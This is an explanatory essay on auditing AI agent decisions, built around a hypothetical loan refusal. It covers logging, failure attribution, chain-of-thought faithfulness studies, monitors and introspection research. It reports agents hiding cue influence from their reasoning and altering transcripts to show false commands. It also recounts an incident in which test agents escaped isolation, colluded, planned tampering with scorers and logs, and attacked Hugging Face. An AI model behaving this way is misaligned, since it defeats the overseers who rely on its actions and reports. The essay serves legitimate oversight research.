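In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order of the additions changes from one run to the next mainly because of batching, as Hydari and Iqbal recount. Many people had attributed the change to the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. The scores for the same request can then differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the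 difference can change which one comes first, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, gives the same explanation. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from Horace He's post that extends the point to other kinds of processor, so different hardware wouldn't help.

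The loan agent's choice of record could thus have depended on how many other customers were using the provider's server at that second, which the lender cannot log. But the effect is likely to matter only for close choices. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several models and processors and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. A choice between two people with the same name could well fall in that range if the model gave little weight to the date of birth.

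Engineers can remove this source of variation. When He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the result, 1,000 runs produced 1,000 identical outputs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), their basic version processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. SGLang now also offers a deterministic mode. A lender that runs its own model can decide whether repeatable output is worth the slower processing, but a lender that rents one depends on what the provider offers.

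To get repeatable output, the lender would also have to repeat the input by feeding the agent the stored results of the original calls. This works only while the agent makes the same calls. Khatchadourian points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that the experimenter needs a rule for calls that have no stored result.

### Finding the faulty step

A complete log may run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have built programs that use the log of a failed run to identify the step at fault, a task known as failure attribution. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one of its examples, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, overlooks a film in it at step 16 and gives a wrong count at step 19, so the decisive error is at step 16.

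DeFA uses a language model to work out which earlier results each step used. It then lists suspicious steps, traces their origins and effects, and chooses the one that best accounts for the failure. It doesn't run the agent again, so it can only estimate whether a correction would have prevented the failure.

Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods, each with three different language models. The simplest method gives the model the whole log and prompts it to find the faulty step. They tested the methods on the 184 failed runs in Who&When and 300 failed text runs from the newer Who&When Pro.

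| Share of runs in which the method found the faulty step | Simple prompt | DeFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, exact step | 14.7–17.9% | 48.9–52.7% |
| Who&When, within three steps | 60.9–72.8% | 69.0–71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, exact step | 68.3–71.7% | 76.3–80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, within three steps | 89.3–91.7% | 92.7–95.3% |

DeFA is much better than the simple prompt at finding the exact step in Who&When, but the two get within three steps about equally often. DeFA's advantage may be modest for an engineer who will read that part of the log anyway. An error of three steps matters more in an explanation to a customer, since the step that searched for a credit record and the step that wrote the income could be three steps apart.

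The higher scores on Who&When Pro are probably a poor guide to cases like the loan. Each failure in that collection was made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes it possible to know which step caused the failure, but an inserted error can look out of place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports give-away cues in Who&When Pro. In another collection, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 only because it did better on the inserted ones. The loan agent's errors arose naturally, so it is safer to expect a success rate of around 50%.

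People often agree on where a failed run went wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each looked for the critical error in 486 failed runs. At least two of them chose the same answer in 98.2% of the customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and in 91.9% of the programming runs, which averaged 120. But annotators can agree and still be wrong, and neither people nor programs can find a step missing from the log.

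The definition of a decisive error also doesn't cover the loan example. Either wrong figure alone is enough for a refusal, so no single step in the run meets the definition, but a program required to name one step will still name one.

### A log entry that would have kept the evidence

*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial firms, sets out four levels of logging. Tier 0 keeps almost nothing and suits low-stakes work under human oversight. Tier 1 keeps prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes, so engineers can reproduce a problem. Tier 2 adds the reasoning text that the model writes before each call. FINOS recommends this tier for customer-facing decisions, so the loan agent would need at least Tier 2. Tier 3 adds fuller context and protection against tampering, for uses such as high-risk financial transactions and fully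 autonomous systems.

FINOS recommends recording all input data "used in decision-making" and the reasoning behind each value that the agent passes to a tool. A lender could follow this and still lose important evidence. The applicant's own credit record arguably wasn't "used", because the agent never opened it. The reasoning behind a value also doesn't show whether the harness changed the value afterwards.

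The format of the log matters as well as its scope. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result, and for the definitions of all the tools available to the model. However, *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the name of the model that responded but makes the model's input messages "Opt-In". A firm that switches on only the recommended fields will therefore have no record of the input that led to a response. The standard is also still changing. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists these records as "Development", and according to the software vendor Greptime (2026), tool definitions were added in version 1.38 and a separate record for retrieval in version 1.40.

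The following entry would have kept the evidence in the loan case. Its values illustrate one way in which the case could have unfolded.

| Field | Content in the loan case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, times and attempt number of each call | Figures sent at 10:05, first attempt | Did a retry cause the delay? |
| Model requested, model that responded, settings actually sent | Model version; temperature 1 | Could chance have changed the choice, and is the same model still available? |
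| Complete input to the model | Instructions, application form, earlier results, in order | Had the model received the applicant's date of birth and the word "monthly"? |
| Tools on offer, with full schemas | Credit search by name only; writing tool with a field "income", no unit; both available from 10:00 | Could the agent have searched by date of birth, known the unit or written earlier? |
| Search query and all candidates, in order | Two records, namesake first, each with a date of birth | Was the right record on the list? |
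| Record opened, with its version and the values read | Namesake's record as it stood that day; debts of 2,000 a month | What did the agent read before the agency updated the record? |
| Value as the model wrote it | 4,000 | Did the model make the mistake? |
| Value after conversion, with any defaults marked | 4,000; harness made no change | Did the harness make it? |
| Value as stored, with its unit | 4,000 a year | How did the lender's system interpret it? |
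| Pipeline events and what triggered them | Timer started validation at 10:02 | Did the model or the software fix the order? |
| Reasoning text, labelled as a stated reason | "The name matches the application" | What reason did the model give? |

In this version of events, responsibility for the timing is shared. The model could have written the figures before 10:02, but the pipeline didn't wait for it. The lender would probably need its own fields for conversions and pipeline events, because these depend on its systems.

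Some providers hide their models' reasoning, so a firm may be unable to obtain the reasoning text. FINOS concludes that firms using such models can't fully reach Tier 3 and should document the limitation. The rest of the entry doesn't depend on whether the provider shares reasoning.

A log can also look complete when tool calls are missing. In another *DFAH-Bench* experiment, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The damaged records still agreed perfectly with each other, and all passed a format check. A check for expected tool names caught the deletions in only 24 of the 48 runs, because the other 24 didn't require any tools. Comparing the records with a separate one made by the software that ran the tools caught all 48. The lender could similarly compare the agent's log with the credit agency's record of searches and its own database's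 record of changes.

To protect logs from later edits, FINOS suggests techniques such as hash chaining, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. Altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. FINOS wants outsiders to be able to check the chain without special access to the provider's systems. But hash chaining doesn't make the entries true, and it would have preserved the false temperature of zero in Khatchadourian's logs.

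### Privacy and storage

A log this detailed creates privacy risks. To keep every candidate from the credit search, the lender has to store information about people who never applied for a loan, including the namesake. FINOS acknowledges that such logging conflicts with customers' privacy, and it recommends Tier 0 where the risk of leaking data outweighs the benefit of an audit trail. Tier 0 is a poor fit for a lender that must explain refusals.

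The lender can reduce the risk by storing less about the candidates the agent didn't open. To establish whether the right record was on the list, it needs each candidate's position, an internal reference and a note of whether the date of birth matched the application, but not the candidate's debts. For the record the agent did open, the lender needs the values the agent read. A hash of the record takes up little space and reveals little, but as Khatchadourian notes, a hash can show that something changed without showing what. If the agency has since overwritten the record, the lender can't recover the figure of 2,000 from the hash.

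The size of the log is an easier problem. Each input contains the whole conversation so far, so a log that stores every input separately repeats the early messages. If each of *n* rounds adds *k* tokens, the log grows to *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 20 rounds of 1,000 tokens, that is 210,000 tokens for a conversation of 20,000. The lender can avoid this repetition by storing each message once and listing, for every call, which messages the model received. If the harness shortens or summarizes older messages to save space, the log must also include the shortened version, because that is what the model received.

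A lender might also save space by keeping full entries only for refusals, since refused applicants are the most likely to complain. But the same search fault could match another applicant to the record of a namesake with smaller debts and lead the lender to approve a loan it should have refused. That applicant has little reason to complain, and without full entries for approvals the lender couldn't count such cases.

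## Reasons the model writes before it acts

In the version of the loan case logged above, the agent wrote "The name matches the application" just before it opened the namesake's record. This sentence is only a stated reason, and the lender needs some evidence that it is faithful before relying on it. The lender may still be tempted to pass it on as the explanation, because it is short and in plain English and the model wrote it before anyone had complained.

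### Faithful and plausible

A stated reason is plausible if it convinces readers, so a few readers can judge that. Testing whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it gives an actual cause of the model's choice, requires changing the stated factor and seeing whether the choice, or its probability, changes too.

A reason can also be true but leave out the part that matters. The search returned two records with matching names, the applicant's and a namesake's. The agent presumably wouldn't have opened the namesake's record if her name had been different, so the matching name was probably a cause. But because both names matched, this doesn't explain why the agent opened her record instead of the applicant's. The stated reason omits whatever decided between the two, perhaps their order in the list. A busy reader could easily overlook this, because "the name matches" sounds like a complete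 reason.

Whether the text describes what produced the model's choice is a separate question from whether it affects that choice. A model's reasoning becomes part of its input as it writes, so a careless line can lead to an error. The model can also write an accurate account that has no effect on what it does next. Most experiments test only one of these questions, and readers can easily mistake the result for an answer to the other.

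### Planting a cue

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's choice, so they introduce a cause themselves. They give the model a question with and without a cue that favours one answer, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning text mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought) recounts that the feature shifted the answers, although the reasoning never mentioned it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text affects the answer by cutting it short, rewording it, replacing it with filler or inserting mistakes. Chen and colleagues (2025) then ran the planted-cue test on models trained to reason at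 length. When these models used a cue, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to the summary in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

The test has become harder to run. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted cues much less often than earlier models and "in some settings essentially not at all", as quoted in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. If a model ignores a cue, we learn little from its failure to mention it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many models failed to mention the cue in those cases too. Under the definition used here, omitting a cue that had no effect isn't unfaithful. But the cue may have made the wrong answer more likely without changing the model's answer,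 and a single run can't show whether it did.

### The same cue from a user and from a tool

Most of these tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues built a test called FACE-Eval to find out whether that matters (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, 2026). Its scenarios concern questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue reveals which side the user prefers, and the researchers check whether the model tailors its answer to match.

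The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with exactly the same wording in both places. The cue was either a summary that stated the preference directly or raw material, such as a chain of emails, from which the model had to infer it. There were 5 kinds of preference with 2 sides each, 5 sources (including emails and browsing history), 5 ways of delivering the cue and 20 scenarios for each kind of preference, which makes 5,000 samples. Another 100 had no cue. The researchers ran 15 open-weight models, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, three times on each sample.

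Earlier tests counted a reasoning text as faithful if it mentioned the cue. Gema and colleagues required more, because a model can mention a preference once and then argue for that side throughout without ever recording a decision to do so. They therefore measured:

- the cue-following rate, which is the share of cued answers that take the user's preferred side
- the verbalized commitment rate, which is the share of those cue-following answers whose reasoning records the decision to tailor the answer

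Together these give the share of all cued answers that follow the preference with no such record:

unverbalized adoption rate = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

Suppose a model follows the cue and takes the user's side in half of its cued answers, and records the decision in its reasoning in 30% of those. The rate of following the cue without recording the decision is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. If the model recorded the decision 80% of the time, the rate would fall to 0.10. A model that followed the cue in a tenth of its answers and never recorded the decision would also score 0.10, so the combined rate is hard to interpret without the two rates used to calculate it.

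All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a user message, whether the cue was a summary or raw material. The verbalized commitment rate was 0.08 lower for tools in GLM 5.2 and 0.77 lower in OLMo 3.1-32B. Unverbalized adoption was higher for tools on every model, by between 0.03 and 0.21. Raw material also led to fewer recorded decisions than summaries did, on every model and in both places. Raw material is harder to understand, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Eleven of the models rated how clearly each cue revealed the preference, and a difference of 0.13 to 0.14 remained between summaries and raw material with similar ratings.

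The loan agent worked from raw records returned by a tool, a combination that produced the fewest recorded decisions on all 15 models. A lender should therefore not read much into the absence of a factor from its agent's reasoning. But this result may not apply to debt figures, because models may have learned to be discreet about users' political opinions but not about their debts.

A more basic limit is that FACE-Eval can't show why a model picks a tool, because the researchers wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves and had the model continue from the result. The loan agent did pick a record after reading a list of candidates that a tool returned, but FACE-Eval doesn't cover that choice either, because it measures only written answers and the agent's next output was another tool call.

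Some answers may also have matched the cue by coincidence. Each cue pointed to one of two sides, so a model that ignored the cue but still took a side would match it about half the time. The cue-following rates, averaged over the models, were between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue. Some matches could still be coincidental, and if models ignore cues from tools more often, such matches could account for part of the gap. The researchers say they can't identify the gap's cause.

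Instructing a model to explain itself does not reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unverbalized adoption between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed the influence of user cues less often. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference. The two GPT-OSS models recorded more of their decisions when set to a higher reasoning effort, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear improvement.

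The reasoning text also added surprisingly little for a reader who already had the rest of the transcript. GPT-5.6-Luna scored transcripts from eight of the models for signs of tailoring. With the reasoning included, it scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one in 71% to 73% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the reasoning lowered that figure by one or two percentage points when the cue came from the user and had no detectable effect when the cue came from a tool. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, by two to three points in both cases. The text therefore has some use, but an investigator who has the inputs and the action already has most of what this kind of monitor can use.

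### Between the reasoning and the act

A model's action can fail to match its reasoning in two ways. The model may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or it may reach a conclusion and then do something else. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator to distinguish the two, where a program can calculate a reasonable move for every hand.

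The agents first estimated their chance of winning and the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in. They then restated a rule for comparing the two numbers, wrote a decision on a separate line and made their move. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the share at 0.167, then restated the rule, which was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. The difference was 0.253, so the rule called for a raise, but the model wrote "call", mentioned the hand's "marginal strength" and then called.

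The move usually matched the decision line, contradicting it in only 0.7% of Haiku's decisions, 1.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 1.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Conclusions that contradicted the reasoning were much more common, at least for Haiku. Of the 653 errors Wang could analyze, 33% came from misapplying a correctly stated rule, 38% came from a bad estimate of the odds, and the rest were close calls. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied rules made up only 8% of errors. When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose the more cautious move 99.5% of the time. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut its misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

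The low rate of contradiction between conclusion and move is less impressive than it may seem, because the model wrote the decision line immediately before the move and could more or less copy it. Yufeng Wang first measured contradictions with a simple program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise". It reported contradictions in 26% of Haiku's decisions and 22% of Gemini's, but most were false alarms, since a text that weighs several moves mentions all of them. A lender that scans its logs for contradictions could make the same mistake. It would do better to have the agent state its decision in a fixed format before each tool call.

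Such a line would help locate the income error. If the agent had written "the field requires an annual figure" and then "enter 4,000", the lender could see the faulty step from the log alone, though not why the agent made it.

In other settings, a model's text and tool calls differ more openly. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports cases in all six tested models where the model refused a request in its final text after it had already tried to carry out the request through tool calls.

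*When does the model settle on an action?* In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction at once. The probability it gave to the direction it eventually took rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 over the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through. Where the researchers could identify a sentence that committed to a direction, the preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

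A reason that appears late in the text may therefore come after the model has in effect made its choice, so a sentence's position in the log is a poor guide to when the model chose. But an interruption forces a choice the model might still have revised, so the finding doesn't rule out that text after the halfway point affects the choice.

In the same study, Okcu and colleagues also tested whether correct information leads to a correct action. They asked the model factual questions about the grid, such as whether the door was open, at points where its preferred direction changed. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good direction to a worse one, it answered all six questions correctly. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still selected the move into it. Estimates based on the model's internal activity, which a later section covers, also suggest that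 reasoning makes actions more consistent, but not fully consistent, with what the model represents about the grid. In the loan case, a log line that correctly states the applicant's date of birth wouldn't prove that the agent used that date to choose the record.

The written reasoning still affects the model's choice. When the researchers attached reasoning from one situation to the description of another, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the direction that matched the transplanted reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the direction that suited the actual situation. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice switched its preference every time it was less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preference in about 10% of cases.

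The text a model writes seems to matter more when the task is harder for the model. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step in its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions across many subjects, and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The difficulty seems to matter more than the kind of alteration. The alterations were changed numbers in the mathematics tasks and false statements in the others, but changed numbers in difficult arithmetic led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

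The exact figures are less certain. In a random sample, human reviewers found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the harder reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. All three models in the study were also small, and one with extra reasoning training followed far fewer errors.

These results are compatible with those from the grid. Okcu and colleagues made the model choose immediately after the added sentence, while Jia and Mu let it keep writing, which gave it a chance to recover. For the loan agent, copying a debt figure from a record into a form is easy, so it might have entered the same figure whatever its reasoning contained. In that case, correcting a wrong sentence in the reasoning wouldn't have corrected the form. As Jia and Mu point out, text that doesn't affect the answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

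### From an omission to a conclusion

The case against treating reasoning text as an explanation usually runs as follows:

1. The cue changed the choice.
2. The text omits the cue.
3. A text gives the reason for a choice only if it mentions everything that changed the choice.
4. So the text does not give the reason.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Each premise is open to some doubt.

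Saying that the cue changed the agent's choice means that the agent would have chosen differently without it, but two runs can also differ by chance. The agent in the previous section opened the namesake's record 38% of the time, so two runs with identical inputs would disagree in 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 = 47% of cases. A single pair of runs, one with the cue and one without, therefore proves very little. The researcher needs many runs of each kind, and even then learns only how much the cue changed the probability of the choice, not whether it decided one particular run.

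Whether the text omits the cue depends on what counts as mentioning it. Gema and colleagues had two models judge the same texts by the same written criteria. The two models' agreement on whether a text recorded the decision was 0.75 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Using the other judge would have changed the published rates, but the main comparisons held.

Most of the dispute concerns the premise that a text must mention everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this premise is too strong because it assumes a model's internal computation can be read out cleanly as a step-by-step narrative. No summary of a complicated process includes every influence. If the agent writes that the name matches and leaves out the order of the list, the match may still be one of the causes of its choice. The first two premises alone imply only that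 the text is incomplete.

That defence answers the claim that the text is false, but it only partly helps the lender, because an explanation can be useless without being false. A woman who asks why the lender used somebody else's debts learns nothing from being told that the names match, and an engineer who reads only that explanation won't think to check the order of the search results. The omission matters much more to both of them if the missing factor decided between the two records than if it was a minor influence.

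This defence answers *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which challenges the assumption that reasoning text makes a model interpretable. Its survey estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm, including medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). The paper is right that this practice needs evidence, and the planted-cue results are a good reason not to accept the reasoning text without checking it.

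METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, accepted that point but disputed what people had concluded from it. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. The researchers gave three models math problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a riddle in an email and adding 4. A correct answer meant that the model must have used the clue.

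METR then applied two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its written reasoning, and the models often failed it even when the clue was complex. The relaxed standard requires the model either to acknowledge the clue or to write out every major step of its reasoning. Of the 21,272 runs METR examined in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, only three plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

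In one of METR's invented examples, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes the relaxed standard, since all the arithmetic is there, but fails the strict one. The arithmetic is enough for someone who wants to catch a model using a clue, but it wouldn't be enough for a lender. An agent could calculate the debt ratio correctly and show every step, yet give a false account of where the figure came from by attributing the namesake's debts to the applicant's own record.

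METR also gave another model, o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. A firm, however, would be looking for something much rarer. If 1 run in 100 used a hidden shortcut, a detector this accurate would flag 99 of the 100 such runs in a set of 10,000, along with about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct. It would still be a good way to choose which runs to examine.

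The experiment made detection easier in some respects. Models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote a prompt to make them use the clues and kept only the clues they used reliably. Shortcuts are also easier to notice in hard mathematics, because a text that reaches the right answer with no real derivation looks suspicious. There is no similar sign when a model simply opens the first record in a list of two.

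METR's result and Jia and Mu's both suggest that the text is most informative when the model needs it to do the work. FACE-Eval's models recorded fewer decisions when they had to infer the preference, but this may not conflict with the other results. Such an inference may not need any written steps, and FACE-Eval looked for a recorded decision, which is closer to METR's strict standard. By this reasoning, the text is likely to omit the influence of the order of two search results, because that order can affect the model without any written reasoning. A long plan carried out over many calls is more likely to appear.

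METR's evidence supports reading the model's written reasoning during an investigation, but not quoting it to a customer as the reason for a decision.

### Inferring a motive after a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had to determine why the agents attacked. A list of tool calls could not show whether they were trying to steal the answers to the test or wanted something else.

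The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded from several kinds of evidence that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into a target. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate flags without breaking into anything, so they had little need to steal them. In their reasoning and messages, they also repeatedly mentioned a scorer that would read each transcript and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They called agents that had already seen such a flag "poisoned". In the days before the attack, they organized large projects to replace the targets, alter the logs or tamper with the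 scoring, and the attack grew out of one of these projects.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get around, so an investigator who read only the scorer's code would have found nothing to explain the attack. The agents' text included a mistaken premise that made sense of their actions. Such a premise is probably the most useful thing an investigator can get from reasoning text. When an agent behaved differently, its text was different too. In one case, paraphrased in the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, an agent described the activity as malicious and took no part.

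The inference rests on agreement between private reasoning, messages to other agents and actions across hundreds of runs, so it doesn't depend on any single sentence being faithful. It still has weaknesses. Agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited the number of unedited reasoning excerpts, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it notes otherwise.

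The lender has much less evidence than METR, with only one refusal and one sentence of reasoning. It could collect other runs in which the search returned two people with the same name. If the agent wrote "the name matches" every time and nearly always opened the first record, the lender would have good reason to suspect that the order of the list influenced the choice, which it could then test. Asking the model now why it chose that record would add a different kind of evidence, because an explanation written afterward can draw on the outcome and on the question itself.

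Reasoning text may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable, meaning an observer can tell less from it about what the model is doing. METR's detection rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so a lender that moves its agent to a newer model can't assume the rates still apply.

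## Reasons the model gives when asked afterwards

If a manager at the lender asks the agent, "Why did you use that record?", the agent will almost certainly answer, and the answer will probably sound reasonable. The model writes that answer as new text, based on whatever the harness puts in its input, which now includes the manager's question and perhaps the news that the lender refused the loan. It has no stored file of reasons to look up. Even a reason written before the act may not come from a stored one, since *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports signs that a small model puts its reason together as it writes.

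### The same session, a new session and a new model

If the manager asks in the original session, the harness sends the model the whole conversation with the question at the end. The model computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for every token, and it can use the activations of earlier tokens when processing later ones. So when the agent writes its answer, it can still use some of what it computed just before it chose the namesake's record.

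That is the best position the model can be in, but it may still lack information it needs to explain its choice. The harness may have shortened the conversation or dropped the reasoning text. The activations also can't explain why a random draw between two tokens came out as it did. In the earlier example, a complete answer would mention that the agent would have opened the right record in 62% of runs, but the agent can't know this because it has seen only one run.

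If the manager opens a new session and pastes in the log, the value of the model's answer depends on what the log contains. If it contains the complete, exact input, the same version of the model computes practically the same activations again, so little is lost by asking in a new session. An ordinary log contains only the calls and their arguments, which leaves the model in much the same position as an outsider. It may fill the gaps with what usually happens, for example by writing that it chose the record because the date of birth matched, and the log would not show if this was wrong.

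A newer version of the model has different internal workings, so it can't reproduce the activations behind the original choice, even from a complete log. The lender can still use the newer version to analyze the log, and it may well do this better than the old one could. But if it writes "I chose this record", it is describing another model's choice, and the lender may not know the model has changed.

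The wording of the question also matters. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), language models explained the actions of a separate program that manages an energy grid. The prompt told them to explain why the program chose its action. The paper acknowledges that this wording assumes the action was correct, so it treats its failure rates as upper bounds. It did not test a more neutral question, such as "Was this action consistent with the data?" Asking a model "Why did you use that record?" is leading, like the paper's prompt, because it suggests that there was a reason.

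A model can also be asked to write a reason for an action that has already been taken. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model an instruction, the earlier actions, the current web page and the action just taken. The model must then write a rationale that fits before the words "Thus, my action is". A reader who saw only the result would think the rationale came before the action.

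Harder situations may make this worse. *TriEx* (2026) checked poker-playing agents' explanations of their own moves against the state of the game. Most explanations passed as faithful before any shared cards were dealt. Once the agents had shared cards and a longer betting history to consider, the auditors classed a much larger proportion as rationalization, and that proportion stayed about the same through the later rounds. The loan agent had a longer history to consider than a poker player has before the first shared card.

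### How Claude explained a sum

To check a model's account of its own process, researchers need another way to find out what the process was. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers did this for a simple case by tracing the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site, gives the details.

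The model added the two numbers using two paths at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together, the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They had traced the sum in that same conversation and found the same two paths as before.

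The model's account is partly right, because one path does combine the 6 and the 9. It is also a valid proof that the answer is 95. But it misdescribes how the model got that answer, and a reader with only the text would have no reason to suspect this.

The researchers suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a separate process that nobody wrote down. If that is right, an agent asked about a credit record may give the sort of reason a bank clerk would give. The evidence comes from one sum in one small model, however. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

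### Planting a thought

Another approach is to plant a known state inside a model and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026) did this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025.

Lindsey counts a model's report on its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate, would have been different had the state been different, and was not inferred from the model's own earlier output. An agent that rereads its tool calls and correctly infers what it was doing fails the third condition. Its inference may still help the lender, but an employee could make the same inference from the log. Lindsey also requires the model to register the state internally before putting it into words, but did not test this directly.

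The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it was about to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. What remained was a pattern that stood for dust.
2. A prompt told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one.
3. Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered.

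A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before using the word for it, named the right concept and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials with no injected thought, the publicly released models never reported one.

With these rates, a "yes" is strong evidence and a "no" is very weak evidence. If researchers plant a concept in half of all trials, and the model denies it whenever it fails to detect it, the chance that they planted one is still 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 44% after a denial. If the loan agent denied that the order of the search results had influenced it, the lender should give that denial no more weight, and probably less, because nobody has warned the agent to look for that influence.

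The warning made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time with nothing planted and 42% of the time with a planted concept. Only 2 of the 50 answers in the second group suggested that the model had recognized the planted concept.

A further experiment comes closer to the manager's question. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. But when Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 apologized less often and more often accepted the word as its own. In the published examples, it also invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Planting the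 pattern after the answer had no similar effect.

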